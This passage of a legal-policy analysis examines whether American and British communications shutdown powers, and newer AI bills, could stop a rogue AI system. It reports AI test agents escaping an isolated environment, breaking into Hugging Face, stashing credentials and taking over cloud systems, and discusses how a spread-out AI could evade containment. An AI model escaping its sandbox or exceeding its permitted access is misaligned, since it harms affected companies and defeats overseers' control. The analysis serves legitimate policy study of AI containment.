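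The supporters said the bill would restrain the President. A bigger weakness in their argument was that nothing in the text Paller reproduced repealed or narrowed Section 706, so a President could still have used the old statute when the new procedure did not suit him.

In January 2011 Egypt's government cut its citizens off from the internet, and the American bills became harder to defend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the 2010 bill improved on earlier ones, but argued that Egypt's example showed why nobody, including the President, should have the power to turn off the internet. Newsmax reported that the proposal had also returned with a clause excluding court review.

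In February 2011, the sponsors tried to answer their critics by renaming the bill the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act and adding a sentence denying the President and every other federal official "the authority to shut down the Internet". The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet kill switch legislation* (2011) reports that civil liberties groups still objected to any broad government power over the network. On its face, the added sentence would also have limited Section 706, at least for a shutdown of the whole internet, but it would have left open whether a President could close a single exchange or cable.

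The full Senate never voted on the 2010 bill, and the 2011 version also failed, so there is no official record of why. Paller blamed technology and telephone company lobbyists, whom he accused of misleading the press. Fear of a kill switch clearly hurt the bills, but it was probably not the only reason they failed. In 2012 Lieberman and Collins tried again with a bill that left out the emergency power, and the Senate blocked it twice, largely because business groups opposed new security standards.

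The campaign against the kill switch therefore left the older and less restricted power in place.

### American shutdowns that did not use Section 706

American officials have cut off mobile service without involving the President. On 7 July 2005, after suicide bombers attacked London's transport system, officials in New York shut it off in several road tunnels because they feared someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. They did not warn the phone companies.

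The confusion led the federal government to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006. The procedure lets a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security request a shutdown in a small area, such as a tunnel, or across a whole city. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and then contacts the phone companies. It uses a similar process to restore service.

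The protocol's full text is secret. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the government's argument that releasing it could endanger people. The protocol is a procedure for passing on a request. Its published outline does not require a presidential proclamation, so using it is not an exercise of the closing power. The outline also does not explain what law would compel a company that refused.

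BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, carried out the best-known American shutdown on 11 August 2011. It expected a protest over a killing by one of its police officers, and cut power to the mobile equipment in several of its downtown stations for about three hours. BART did not use the protocol either. It could cut the power because it controlled the equipment. The American Civil Liberties Union said the decision was reminiscent of censorship in the Middle East, according to a 2019 news report that News Sniffer archived.

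A local transit agency had shut down communications without any emergency statute, whereas a President could do so under subsection (c) only after a proclamation. The FCC asked for public comments on such shutdowns in 2012 but did not make a rule. California responded to the shutdown in 2013 with a law that generally requires a court order before a public body interrupts communications to protect public safety.

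### Has a minister ever used section 132?

There is no public sign that ministers have ever given a direction under section 132. Web searches for ministerial directions to Ofcom, parliamentary answers, replies to freedom of information requests and the Hansard debates of 2011 found none. One may still have been given, because a direction with limited effects could have stayed secret.

The phone companies' own reports are better evidence. Telefónica's *2019 Report on Transparency in Communications* (2019) covers O2, which it then owned and which ran one of Britain's four national mobile networks. The report lists zero requests to O2 to suspend service in any area between 2014 and 2018. For interception warrants, which the law forbids companies to disclose, it gives "not available" instead of a number, so the zeros for suspensions look like real counts, though they cover only one company and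 five years.

BT's *UK and Global Legal Information* is less helpful. It explains British laws on privacy and free expression, including national security notices and orders to block websites, but leaves out section 132. A legal guide might be expected to mention even an unused power, so the omission is better evidence that the section is obscure than that it is unused.

### London in 2005

The closest British parallels were in London, and none of them relied on section 132. On the day of the 2005 bombings, the City of London Police asked O2 to restrict its network around Aldgate, near one of the explosions. O2 switched on a system called Access Overload Control, which blocked ordinary customers so that emergency workers with specially registered phones could get through. It stayed on from about noon until 4.45 p.m.

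The police relied on a procedure that the government had agreed with the mobile companies. No minister gave a direction, and Ofcom was not involved. The request also went against the senior officers coordinating the response across London, who had decided that morning not to use the system, partly because they feared causing panic. O2 acted without making the checks that the procedure required.

A committee of the London Assembly later questioned O2, Vodafone, BT and Cable & Wireless about that day, and the Greater London Authority's *Report of the 7 July Review Committee* (2006) includes the transcript. The government has since replaced the system with the Mobile Telecommunications Privileged Access Scheme, created under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. According to Telefónica, a police commander using the new scheme declares a major incident and asks the networks to monitor their traffic.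 If the networks become congested, the commander can ask them to consider giving emergency workers priority.

### The riots of 2011

In early 2011 the culture department gave a major cyber attack as its example of a threat that would justify using section 132. Harding's article, which quoted the department, assumed that mass civil unrest would also justify it. Five months later, riots spread across English cities and ministers had to decide whether to use the power.

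Prime Minister David Cameron briefly raised the idea of giving the authorities more power to disrupt mobile phones and social networks during unrest, according to the Associated Press (2011). The acting head of the Metropolitan Police told MPs that he had considered asking for social networks to be switched off but doubted it would be legal. By 6 September 2011 the government had dropped the idea. A minister told the House of Lords that the government was not seeking additional powers to close social media networks (Hansard, 2011). The companies had agreed instead to remove illegal content and, where appropriate, close accounts.

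Ministers already had powers under section 132, as the legal news service Out-Law News pointed out at the time. Those powers would have poorly suited what the police wanted. A minister could have had a mobile network suspended, but a social network, like a chatbot, is probably not a communications service under the Act. The minister would have had to cut off everyone in the area to stop some of them from using one app.

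A committee of MPs that examined the riots concluded that switching off social media during widespread disorder would be "actively unhelpful". It quoted one person who had changed his mind about suspension because the police had restored order without it. This objection is as much about practicality as free speech, and it would weaken a minister's claim that a suspension was necessary in similar circumstances.

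### The Underground's Wi-Fi in 2019

On 17 April 2019, during protests in London by the climate group Extinction Rebellion, Transport for London cut the Wi-Fi on the Underground at the request of the British Transport Police, according to Computer Weekly's *TfL suspends Wi-Fi service as Extinction Rebellion spreads* (2019). Passengers could not connect in the morning rush hour. The Independent reported that nobody had told the public beforehand. The police said they wanted to protect safety and to "prevent and deter serious disruption".

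The legal basis was a contract between Transport for London and Virgin Media, which supplied the Wi-Fi. *Freedom on the Net 2020*, a report by Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, found that an appendix to the contract sets out how to carry out orders from the police or security agencies to cut or restrict the service temporarily.

Freedom House writes that the police "ordered" the cut, while Computer Weekly calls it a request. Neither company is reported to have objected. If either had, the difference would have mattered, because defying a direction under section 132 is a crime and breaching a contract is not.

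### Speed, compliance and side effects

All these closures were quick because somebody had prepared for them or already controlled the equipment. Wilson had a condition in every radio licence, BART could cut the power in its own stations, and Transport for London had an agreed procedure. Section 132 has no comparable record. A minister, Ofcom and the provider would have to work through it for the first time during an emergency. The American government has draft orders, but it has not closed a network under Section 706 since the 1940s.

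Acting quickly can also lead to mistakes. In 2005 O2 skipped the checks and so acted on a request that the officers in overall charge had not approved. The questions in Standard Operating Procedure 303 are meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but they add a step.

The modern cases are weak evidence that operators would comply with a shutdown order. Operators cooperated, but the requests were small and came from police forces or transport bodies they already worked with. Telefónica states that it negotiates suspensions with the emergency authorities and can resist one that would not ease the load on its network, but a legal order would remove that choice. No modern operator is known to have received an order under either statute, so it is unclear whether a company would obey one that it thought unlawful or ruinous.

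Even small closures affected many people who had nothing to do with the danger. O2 told the London Assembly's committee that several hundred thousand calls, possibly more than a million, failed during the restriction around Aldgate. Some callers would have been trying to find out whether their relatives were alive. The restriction could also shut out emergency workers without a registered phone.

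The 2019 cut lasted 16 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Greater London, United Kingdom* (2019). Most Underground platforms had no mobile signal at the time, so passengers there lost their only connection. Protesters still climbed onto a train at Canary Wharf that day, on a line outside the Underground. In San Francisco, BART's shutdown prompted new protests against the shutdown itself. Four days later BART had to close several stations, and by then hackers had published its customers' personal details.

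The wartime measures outlasted the fighting. The US government kept control of the telephone lines until the end of July 1919, more than eight months after the armistice. Amateur radio operators could not transmit again until that October.

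## Whether such an order would stop a networked AI system

An order under Section 706 or section 132 could cut an AI system off from the outside world, but it would leave the system's computers running. A model runs on processors, which need electricity and cooling but no outside connection. The model needs a connection only to receive requests, send answers and act on other people's computers.

Congress and Parliament wrote the two statutes to control communications, so both act on a data centre's network connection rather than on its computers. Disconnecting a telephone exchange effectively stops it, because all it does is carry calls. But an AI model in a disconnected data centre could keep writing software or running experiments, and it could resume its outside activity if someone restored the link.

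Disconnection would still stop most of the harm a system does remotely. If AI agents in a data centre were attacking a hospital's computers, they could not send further instructions once the link went down. Any program they had already left on those computers might keep running, and the hospital's engineers would have to remove it.

Egypt's internet shutdown in January 2011 did not stop all outgoing traffic. Some Egyptian computers carried the Conficker worm, which scans the internet for other machines to infect. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, used those scans as one measure of the shutdown. The scanning dropped at almost the same moment as the country's internet routes disappeared, but some infected computers kept sending out scans, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship. The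 Egyptian providers had withdrawn the routes leading to those computers without blocking the traffic that left them. An order meant to isolate an AI system would have to cover traffic in both directions.

### A model in one company's data centres

If a company ran a model only in its own data centres, all in the country whose government gave the order, officials would have to identify the company, its sites and every link into them. The company would have this information, and the network operators at the other end of the links would have most of it.

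A presidential closure order or an Ofcom direction would then name the company's fibre and satellite links. The government could isolate the model without closing the building, which it has weaker legal grounds to do.

The order would stop the model from answering customers and from acting on outside computers. The processors and the cables between them would keep working. If the company had several sites, the order would also have to name the private links between them, or the sites could keep working as one system.

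Everyone who used the company's products would lose them, including other businesses that had built the model into their own services. The company's engineers might lose access too, since staff often manage data centres from elsewhere, and they would then have to travel to the site to switch anything off. The government could leave one link open for them, but the data centre would then not be fully isolated.

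In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down an AI system that has not spread beyond data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. They rate data-centre restrictions as highly ready, meaning that no technological obstacle remains, but describe all their ratings as preliminary.

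They are writing about stopping the computers, though, which neither statute clearly allows. They also assume that the authorities know where the hardware is. They think governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres, but that there is not yet even a working prototype of a chip that reports its own location.

A network order would therefore work in this case while the links stayed closed. A company willing and able to switch off its own machines could achieve more without such an order.

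### Agents on rented servers in several countries

Suppose that AI agents are running on servers rented from cloud companies in the United States, Britain and Singapore. An agent usually combines a model that decides each step with a program that carries it out, and the two may run in different places. Officials would have to find the servers, the companies that own them and the computers that run the model.

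Whether such an order would stop the system depends largely on where the model runs. If every agent relied on a model in one company's data centre, cutting that data centre's links would disable all of them, wherever their servers were. If each server held its own copy of the model, the authorities would have to deal with the servers one by one.

An American order could close network facilities in the United States, and a British direction could restrict providers in the United Kingdom. Neither would disconnect a server in Singapore from the rest of the world. The British minister could have domestic operators restricted from carrying traffic to and from that server, and the wording of section 132 fits such a restriction fairly well. Section 706 fits less well, because its closing power shuts a whole facility. To filter selected traffic, the President would probably have to direct a government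 department to take control of the facility.

The servers abroad would keep running and could still reach each other and any country that had not blocked them. At home, the cloud company's other customers would be the most likely to lose service. One data centre may serve thousands of businesses, and closing its links would disconnect all of them to stop a few rented machines. The cloud company could instead suspend the account that rented the machines and leave everyone else online. That would be far less disruptive than any network order, but it requires the company's help and possibly a foreign government's.

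*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats this division of control as the main legal problem with stopping agents, because agents halted at one point may remain active elsewhere. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop at all in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but did not, what was missing was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. The percentages are rough because they rest on the models' judgements, but they suggest that wider legal powers would not be enough without a practical means of using them.

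Finding the source of a cyber-attack may take longer than shutting that source down. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials advising the President on a worldwide cyber-attack. RAND reports that they learned about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The designers chose that interval, so it does not measure how long an investigation takes, but a real investigation in July 2026 took about as long.

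### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes a test of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents began getting out on 8 July and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to the test.

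The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face was able to stop the intrusion because it controlled the computers under attack.

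OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off the agents, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

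On 20 July, OpenAI then stopped the test and blocked outbound network access from the research environment. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that involved the same family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI halted training and use of the model mainly responsible. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and wanted to stop them, but it still needed nine days after blocking network access to finish doing so.

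During the break-in, a network order would have helped very little. Officials did not know whose links to close. They could have disconnected Hugging Face, but that would have cut off the developers who rely on it, and Hugging Face removed the agents without going offline. They might also have spotted the outside services that the agents used as relays. One relay was an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public. Closing Modal's links would have disconnected its other customers too.

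An order would have been most useful between 13 and 20 July. The agents had lost access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not yet blocked their route to the internet. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Closing the research environment's links on 14 July would have ended its contact with the internet six days sooner, but nobody had the evidence to justify doing so at the time.

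A government that could compare both companies' records might have found the source earlier, though OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the OpenAI server name. Neither Section 706 nor section 132 lets anyone demand these companies' records, so the authorities lacked the power to investigate that week.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to agents moving through its internal network. Axios reported that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. If OpenAI had told the government that day, officials could have pressed it to reconsider. But they would have struggled to justify a closure, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company and neither trigger was obviously met.

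By the evening of 20 July, OpenAI was already doing what an order would have required. An order might also have been hard to limit to OpenAI, because part of the research environment ran in a public cloud, where companies commonly share buildings and network links.

### Copies on many private machines

The hardest case is a system whose copies run on thousands of home and office computers. Officials would have to find each machine, or at least the internet connection it uses. A provider can often match an internet address to a customer, but the owner may not know that the computer is running a copy, and a list of affected machines could be out of date before anyone acted on it. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down such a system might be "effectively impossible".

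If only a few machines were running the system, the government could try to have each one disconnected. With many thousands, it would have to choose between disconnecting an incomplete list of machines and ordering every provider in the affected area to shut down service. Only a general shutdown would reach copies that nobody had found, but it would also take all the providers' other customers offline.

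The copies would keep running as long as their machines had power. They would lose most of their ability to spread and to work together, which could help if the danger came from coordination. A copy damaging equipment in its own building could continue without the internet. Copies in other countries would be unaffected.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down a system spread this widely. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, cyber weapons that could reach a very large number of machines, and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area. In the RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with such pulses would take about 150 nuclear detonations in space, with a serious risk that other nuclear powers would retaliate.

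### What a shutdown of the wider internet would need

Vermeer also considered whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice, without other countries' agreement, if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He examined three methods.

The fastest shutdown method would work through routing. Networks constantly announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach. If the few very large networks that connect the others withdrew those announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The government would need simultaneous control of most of the companies that run these large networks, and many are outside the United States.

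Another method is to disable the domain name system, which converts names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine are headquartered in the United States, which makes them easier for a President to reach. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers. Vermeer expects that most lookups would fail only after about a day, and he doubts that losing the name system would hold back a capable AI for long.

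The government could also disconnect the physical links. Vermeer considers disconnecting them all impossible, because there are more than 1,000 active exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. But he thinks closing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Section 706 would reach the American share of these, which is considerable. He cites a 2016 estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Even if the true figure is now much lower, an American order there would disrupt other countries too.

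All three methods would contain the AI system without removing it. People would then have to find and delete its copies, and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to an AI system that has already spread everywhere. He deliberately left local measures out of his study, and notes that when the authorities can identify a specific target, they might cut power to a group of data centres or a region. His findings are therefore little evidence against the effectiveness of an order aimed at one company's links.

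### Egypt in 2011, and why Britain would be harder

A government can disconnect most of a country quickly, as Egypt's did in 2011. On the night of 27 January, during mass protests, it ordered internet providers to stop service. About 2,500 of the 2,928 blocks of Egyptian internet addresses visible from abroad disappeared within 20 minutes, according to Lantern's summary of the study by Dainotti and colleagues. A little over an hour after the shutdown began, 176 were left. The shutdown lasted more than five days, and most of the blocks came back within half an hour on 2 February.

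The companies complied. Vodafone Egypt said in a statement, quoted in Harding's 2011 article on Britain's powers, that Egyptian law required it to. Their compliance is better evidence of how large operators respond to a national order than anything in the American or British record, although they were obeying an authoritarian government during an uprising.

The shutdown was never quite complete. CircleID (2011) reported that 239 Egyptian networks, about 9% of the total, were still reachable on 28 January, and that only one provider, Noor, appeared untouched. According to Lantern, the routes that stayed open included those of the stock exchange and two national banks, which lasted until the evening of 31 January. Telephone lines also kept working, and activists abroad set up dial-up connections for Egyptians, with people sharing the numbers by fax and shortwave radio.

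Disconnecting nine networks in ten is a success for a government trying to stop protesters from organising, but it might not stop an AI system, because any copies on the remaining networks could continue to act. If the government exempted banks and hospitals, some of the computers it most wanted to protect would still be connected.

Britain would be harder to disconnect. Harding reported in 2011 that it had more than 3,000 independent internet providers and at least ten undersea cables. The London Internet Exchange handled 80% of the country's traffic, but closing it would not have stopped the rest. Many providers had private links to each other and to networks abroad, and some mobile companies could have sent traffic through Germany or Spain. Peter Gradwell, the internet provider quoted in the same article, expected a substitute network to form quite quickly.

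Those figures are fifteen years old, and the number of providers makes a shutdown look harder than it would be. A handful of companies serve most British households, so Ofcom could take most of the population offline by issuing a few directions. Reaching the thousands of smaller networks would be much slower. A researcher whose team was studying the Egyptian shutdown told Scientific American that "anything is possible" if a government has clear legal authority and a plan. Britain has the authority, at least on paper, but has published no plan for using it.

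### What a national shutdown would cost

AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports the best-known estimate of the economic damage from Egypt's internet shutdown. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calculated that the blocked services made up 3% to 4% of the economy. It put the loss at $18 million a day, or about $90 million in all, and warned that the long-term harm to foreign investment could be greater.

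The same method gives much larger figures for richer countries. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so losing 3% to 4% of output would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion a day. Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so the same percentage loss would cost around £250 million to £330 million a day. These estimates are crude and probably too low, because they include only communications services and not the shops, factories and banks that could not work without them.

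Broader surveys don't fill the gap. Brookings (2016) estimated that 81 shutdowns in the year to June 2016 cost more than $2.4 billion, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. That total is a decade old and includes many partial shutdowns, such as blocks on social media.

Financial estimates also leave out the danger to life. Brookings noted that Egyptian hospitals lost access to online information. Vermeer lists public safety, traffic control, the financial system, military functions and the industrial controls of essential services among the things that now depend on the internet. American police and fire services use FirstNet, a mobile network that AT&T runs for them partly on its commercial equipment. British telephone companies are due to retire the old analogue network by the end of January 2027 and have been moving landlines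 onto broadband. A broadband shutdown would therefore also cut off many home telephones, including their 999 calls, and leave fewer of the kind of telephone lines that kept some Egyptians connected.

A shutdown would also cut off the people trying to stop the AI system. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July attack by contacting each other and comparing what they had found, which a national shutdown on 19 July would have made much harder. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried models that other companies provide over the internet, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. That model would still have worked during a shutdown, while the others would have been unreachable.

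### The case for a narrow order

Most of these harms come from how much of the network the order covers. An order against one data centre would affect one company's customers and leave the emergency services, the banks and the investigators online. It could also be carried out quickly. OpenAI blocked its research environment's outbound traffic on the day it discovered the connection to Hugging Face, and Egypt's providers withdrew most of the country's routes in 20 minutes. Disabling a few links to one site is a smaller job than either, if the operators know which links to disable.

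A shutdown order could be useful even if it were temporary and imperfect. A closure of a few hours could stop an attack while engineers worked out what the agents had done. If the order turned out to be a mistake, the operators could restore the links, and the company would have lost some hours of business. Officials who know they can correct a mistake may be willing to act on weaker evidence, which matters when the evidence takes a week to arrive.

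An order is usually unnecessary when the company cooperates, as was the case with OpenAI by 20 July. But a company might delay because it doubted the evidence, feared losing customers or, like the staff on call in June, misjudged the danger. The agents might also have taken over the systems the company needed to disconnect them. In either situation, the network operators at the other end of the fibre could carry out the order without the company's help.

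A more serious difficulty is that the largest AI companies have many sites and often rent space or computing power from others, so a narrow order would have to cover dozens of links across several data centres, some shared with hospitals or government departments. The authorities would need an up-to-date list of those links, and the operators would need to have practised disabling them. Vermeer and the RAND exercise both stress planning before a crisis, and Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should start tracking AI hardware soon because delay will make this harder.

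A narrow order would also leave the building's computers working, with the model still on them. If the company refused to switch them off, the government would need another legal power to make it do so.

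## Other powers and the bills written for AI

The US government has forced a leading AI model offline once, in June 2026. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, without interfering with any network.

### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

Anthropic, one of the largest American AI companies, had built a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released the model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June, used classifiers to screen requests and divert those about cyber security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

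On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including the company's own employees. According to Perez's reconstruction from Anthropic's statements and press reports, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Axios reported the next day that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

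The government has not published the directive or named the statute behind it. Anthropic said officials cited "national security authorities". The officials pointed to a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about the danger. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

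Access came back in stages. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and on 1 July it made Fable available worldwide again, 19 days after withdrawing it. Perez highlights this gradual reopening, which depended on evidence that the company had fixed the problem, and finds that laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit that stage. Section 706 and section 132 omit it too, since neither sets out what a company must show before it can reconnect.

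The government did not need a communications statute because export law controls who may receive a product, however it is delivered. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of American technology, even to foreigners already in the United States. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. If the directive rested on that Act, the President did not have to issue a proclamation. Anthropic would also have had little chance of winning in court, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

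However, the order only barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic withdrew it more widely only because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans, and the processors could have kept running the model for American staff. The episode is good evidence that the US government can get a commercial model withdrawn within hours if the owner controls it and obeys, but it provides little evidence about a model that has escaped its owner.

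The government got a similar result that month just by asking OpenAI to delay the release of its GPT-5.6 model, which OpenAI did under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive acknowledged the risks of advanced AI and AI agents but did not specify who could order a model halted.

### What two older American statutes could add

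The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make companies accept and prioritise government contracts. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In an AI emergency, he might order a cloud company to turn its processors over to government work, which would displace the AI system running on them. The company could object that Congress designed the Act to obtain what the country needs, not to switch things off.

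The Act would probably be more useful for investigation. It lets the President demand information from industry, and in 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their most powerful models. Officials could have used that power to request records from OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, which neither communications statute allows. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, so an administration would first have to check that the power it wanted was still in force.

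The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would help most when part of the danger is abroad. Once the President has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country, he can prohibit transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. He could bar American cloud companies from renting computers to the foreign customer behind an attack, or from doing business with the foreign owner of a server. The Act would mostly not cover an American company whose AI agents were attacking American hospitals.

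The Act also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and an AI company could argue that the exemption covers its model's answers. The company could also cite the Supreme Court's tariff ruling to argue for a narrow reading of the Act, though the Act expressly mentions prohibiting transactions.

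### Emergency regulations in Britain

Britain's broadest emergency power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the King, on ministers' advice, make temporary regulations to deal with an emergency. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI attack on hospitals would easily qualify. An attack that emptied bank accounts could also qualify, as a disruption to the supply of money, even though section 132 might not cover it.

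The regulations are allowed only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, the need for them is urgent, and existing law is too slow, too uncertain or too weak. Whoever makes the regulations must state that they are proportionate and compatible with human rights. The regulations cannot ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

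Within those limits, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including allowing property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. Ministers could therefore order an operator to switch off the computers in its data centre, which section 132 probably does not allow. The operator might object that existing law was enough because Ofcom could close the data centre's network links, but that objection would fail if the danger came from the computers themselves or if closing the links had not worked.

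The Act's weakness is that officials would have to draft the regulations during the attack, and a data centre that had never planned for such an order might have no way to isolate one model. No government is known to have used Part 2, even during the Covid pandemic.

### National security directions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would update the rules on how essential services protect their computer systems and extend them to large data centres. Part 4 would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations for national security purposes. A minister could use such a direction to make a data centre operator deal with a dangerous system, if this was necessary and proportionate.

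The power covers only organisations that the Bill regulates, which may not include AI developers. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones meant to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service covers large language models and AI agents. If it does not, the minister would have to direct the data centre instead. Where the data centre's operator supplies the building and electricity and tenants run their own machines, the operator could cut a tenant's power but might be unable to stop one model and leave the rest running.

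In the Lords the government also proposed "vendor-related directions". Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and quotes Lord Holmes, who said they would set up "a parallel high-risk vendor regime". Depending on the final wording, a minister might be able to tell hospitals to stop using a particular AI supplier. That would protect the hospitals but leave the supplier's system running.

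Mondaq also reports that the science department, which introduced the Bill, no longer exists, and that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill. If responsibility for telecoms moved too, that department's minister would now be the person most likely to give a section 132 direction. The Cabinet Office handles AI safety, so a minister closing a network to stop an AI system would depend on it for much of the expertise.

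### Sobel's new clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power aimed directly at AI, and eleven other MPs from several parties signed the proposal. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations to confer "last-resort powers" on the Secretary of State to shut down data centres, or AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. Because its opening line uses the word "may", the clause would not itself give the minister any power. The government would still have to make the regulations, and it could choose not to.

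Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Section 132 uses the same standard of evidence but applies it to "any" threat to public safety. A minister could therefore close a network over a much smaller danger than is needed to shut down a data centre.

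The clause covers only AI systems that are "used or deployed", defined as available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A model still in testing would usually fall outside it, however dangerous. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been running an unreleased model in a British data centre, the minister could not have used the power against them.

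Developing superintelligent AI would not by itself trigger the power, which undercuts one of the arguments for the clause. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said the clause would help if the government believed that someone was developing such AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group's account of the clause it worked on with Sobel, describes the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The term appears only in a list of subjects that the minister must cover in a report every six months.

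The clause is much stronger on preparation. The regulations would have to make operators of AI data centres install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide secure communication channels for the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These duties would extend to data centres used for training models. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Neglecting any of these duties would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence or might be about to, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems.

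Within seven days of a shutdown order, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Parliament would not have to approve the order, and the clause sets no end date for it. The High Court could cancel or vary the measures and award compensation, but the clause mentions this remedy only where officials step in over a suspected offence. An operator that obeyed an ordinary shutdown order would probably have to seek judicial review instead. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the text provides for written notice of action that officials have already taken.

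The clause was among those before the Commons in the 16 June debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill evidently went to the Lords without it, because by September peers were asking for the same kind of power.

### The Lords amendment and the government's answer

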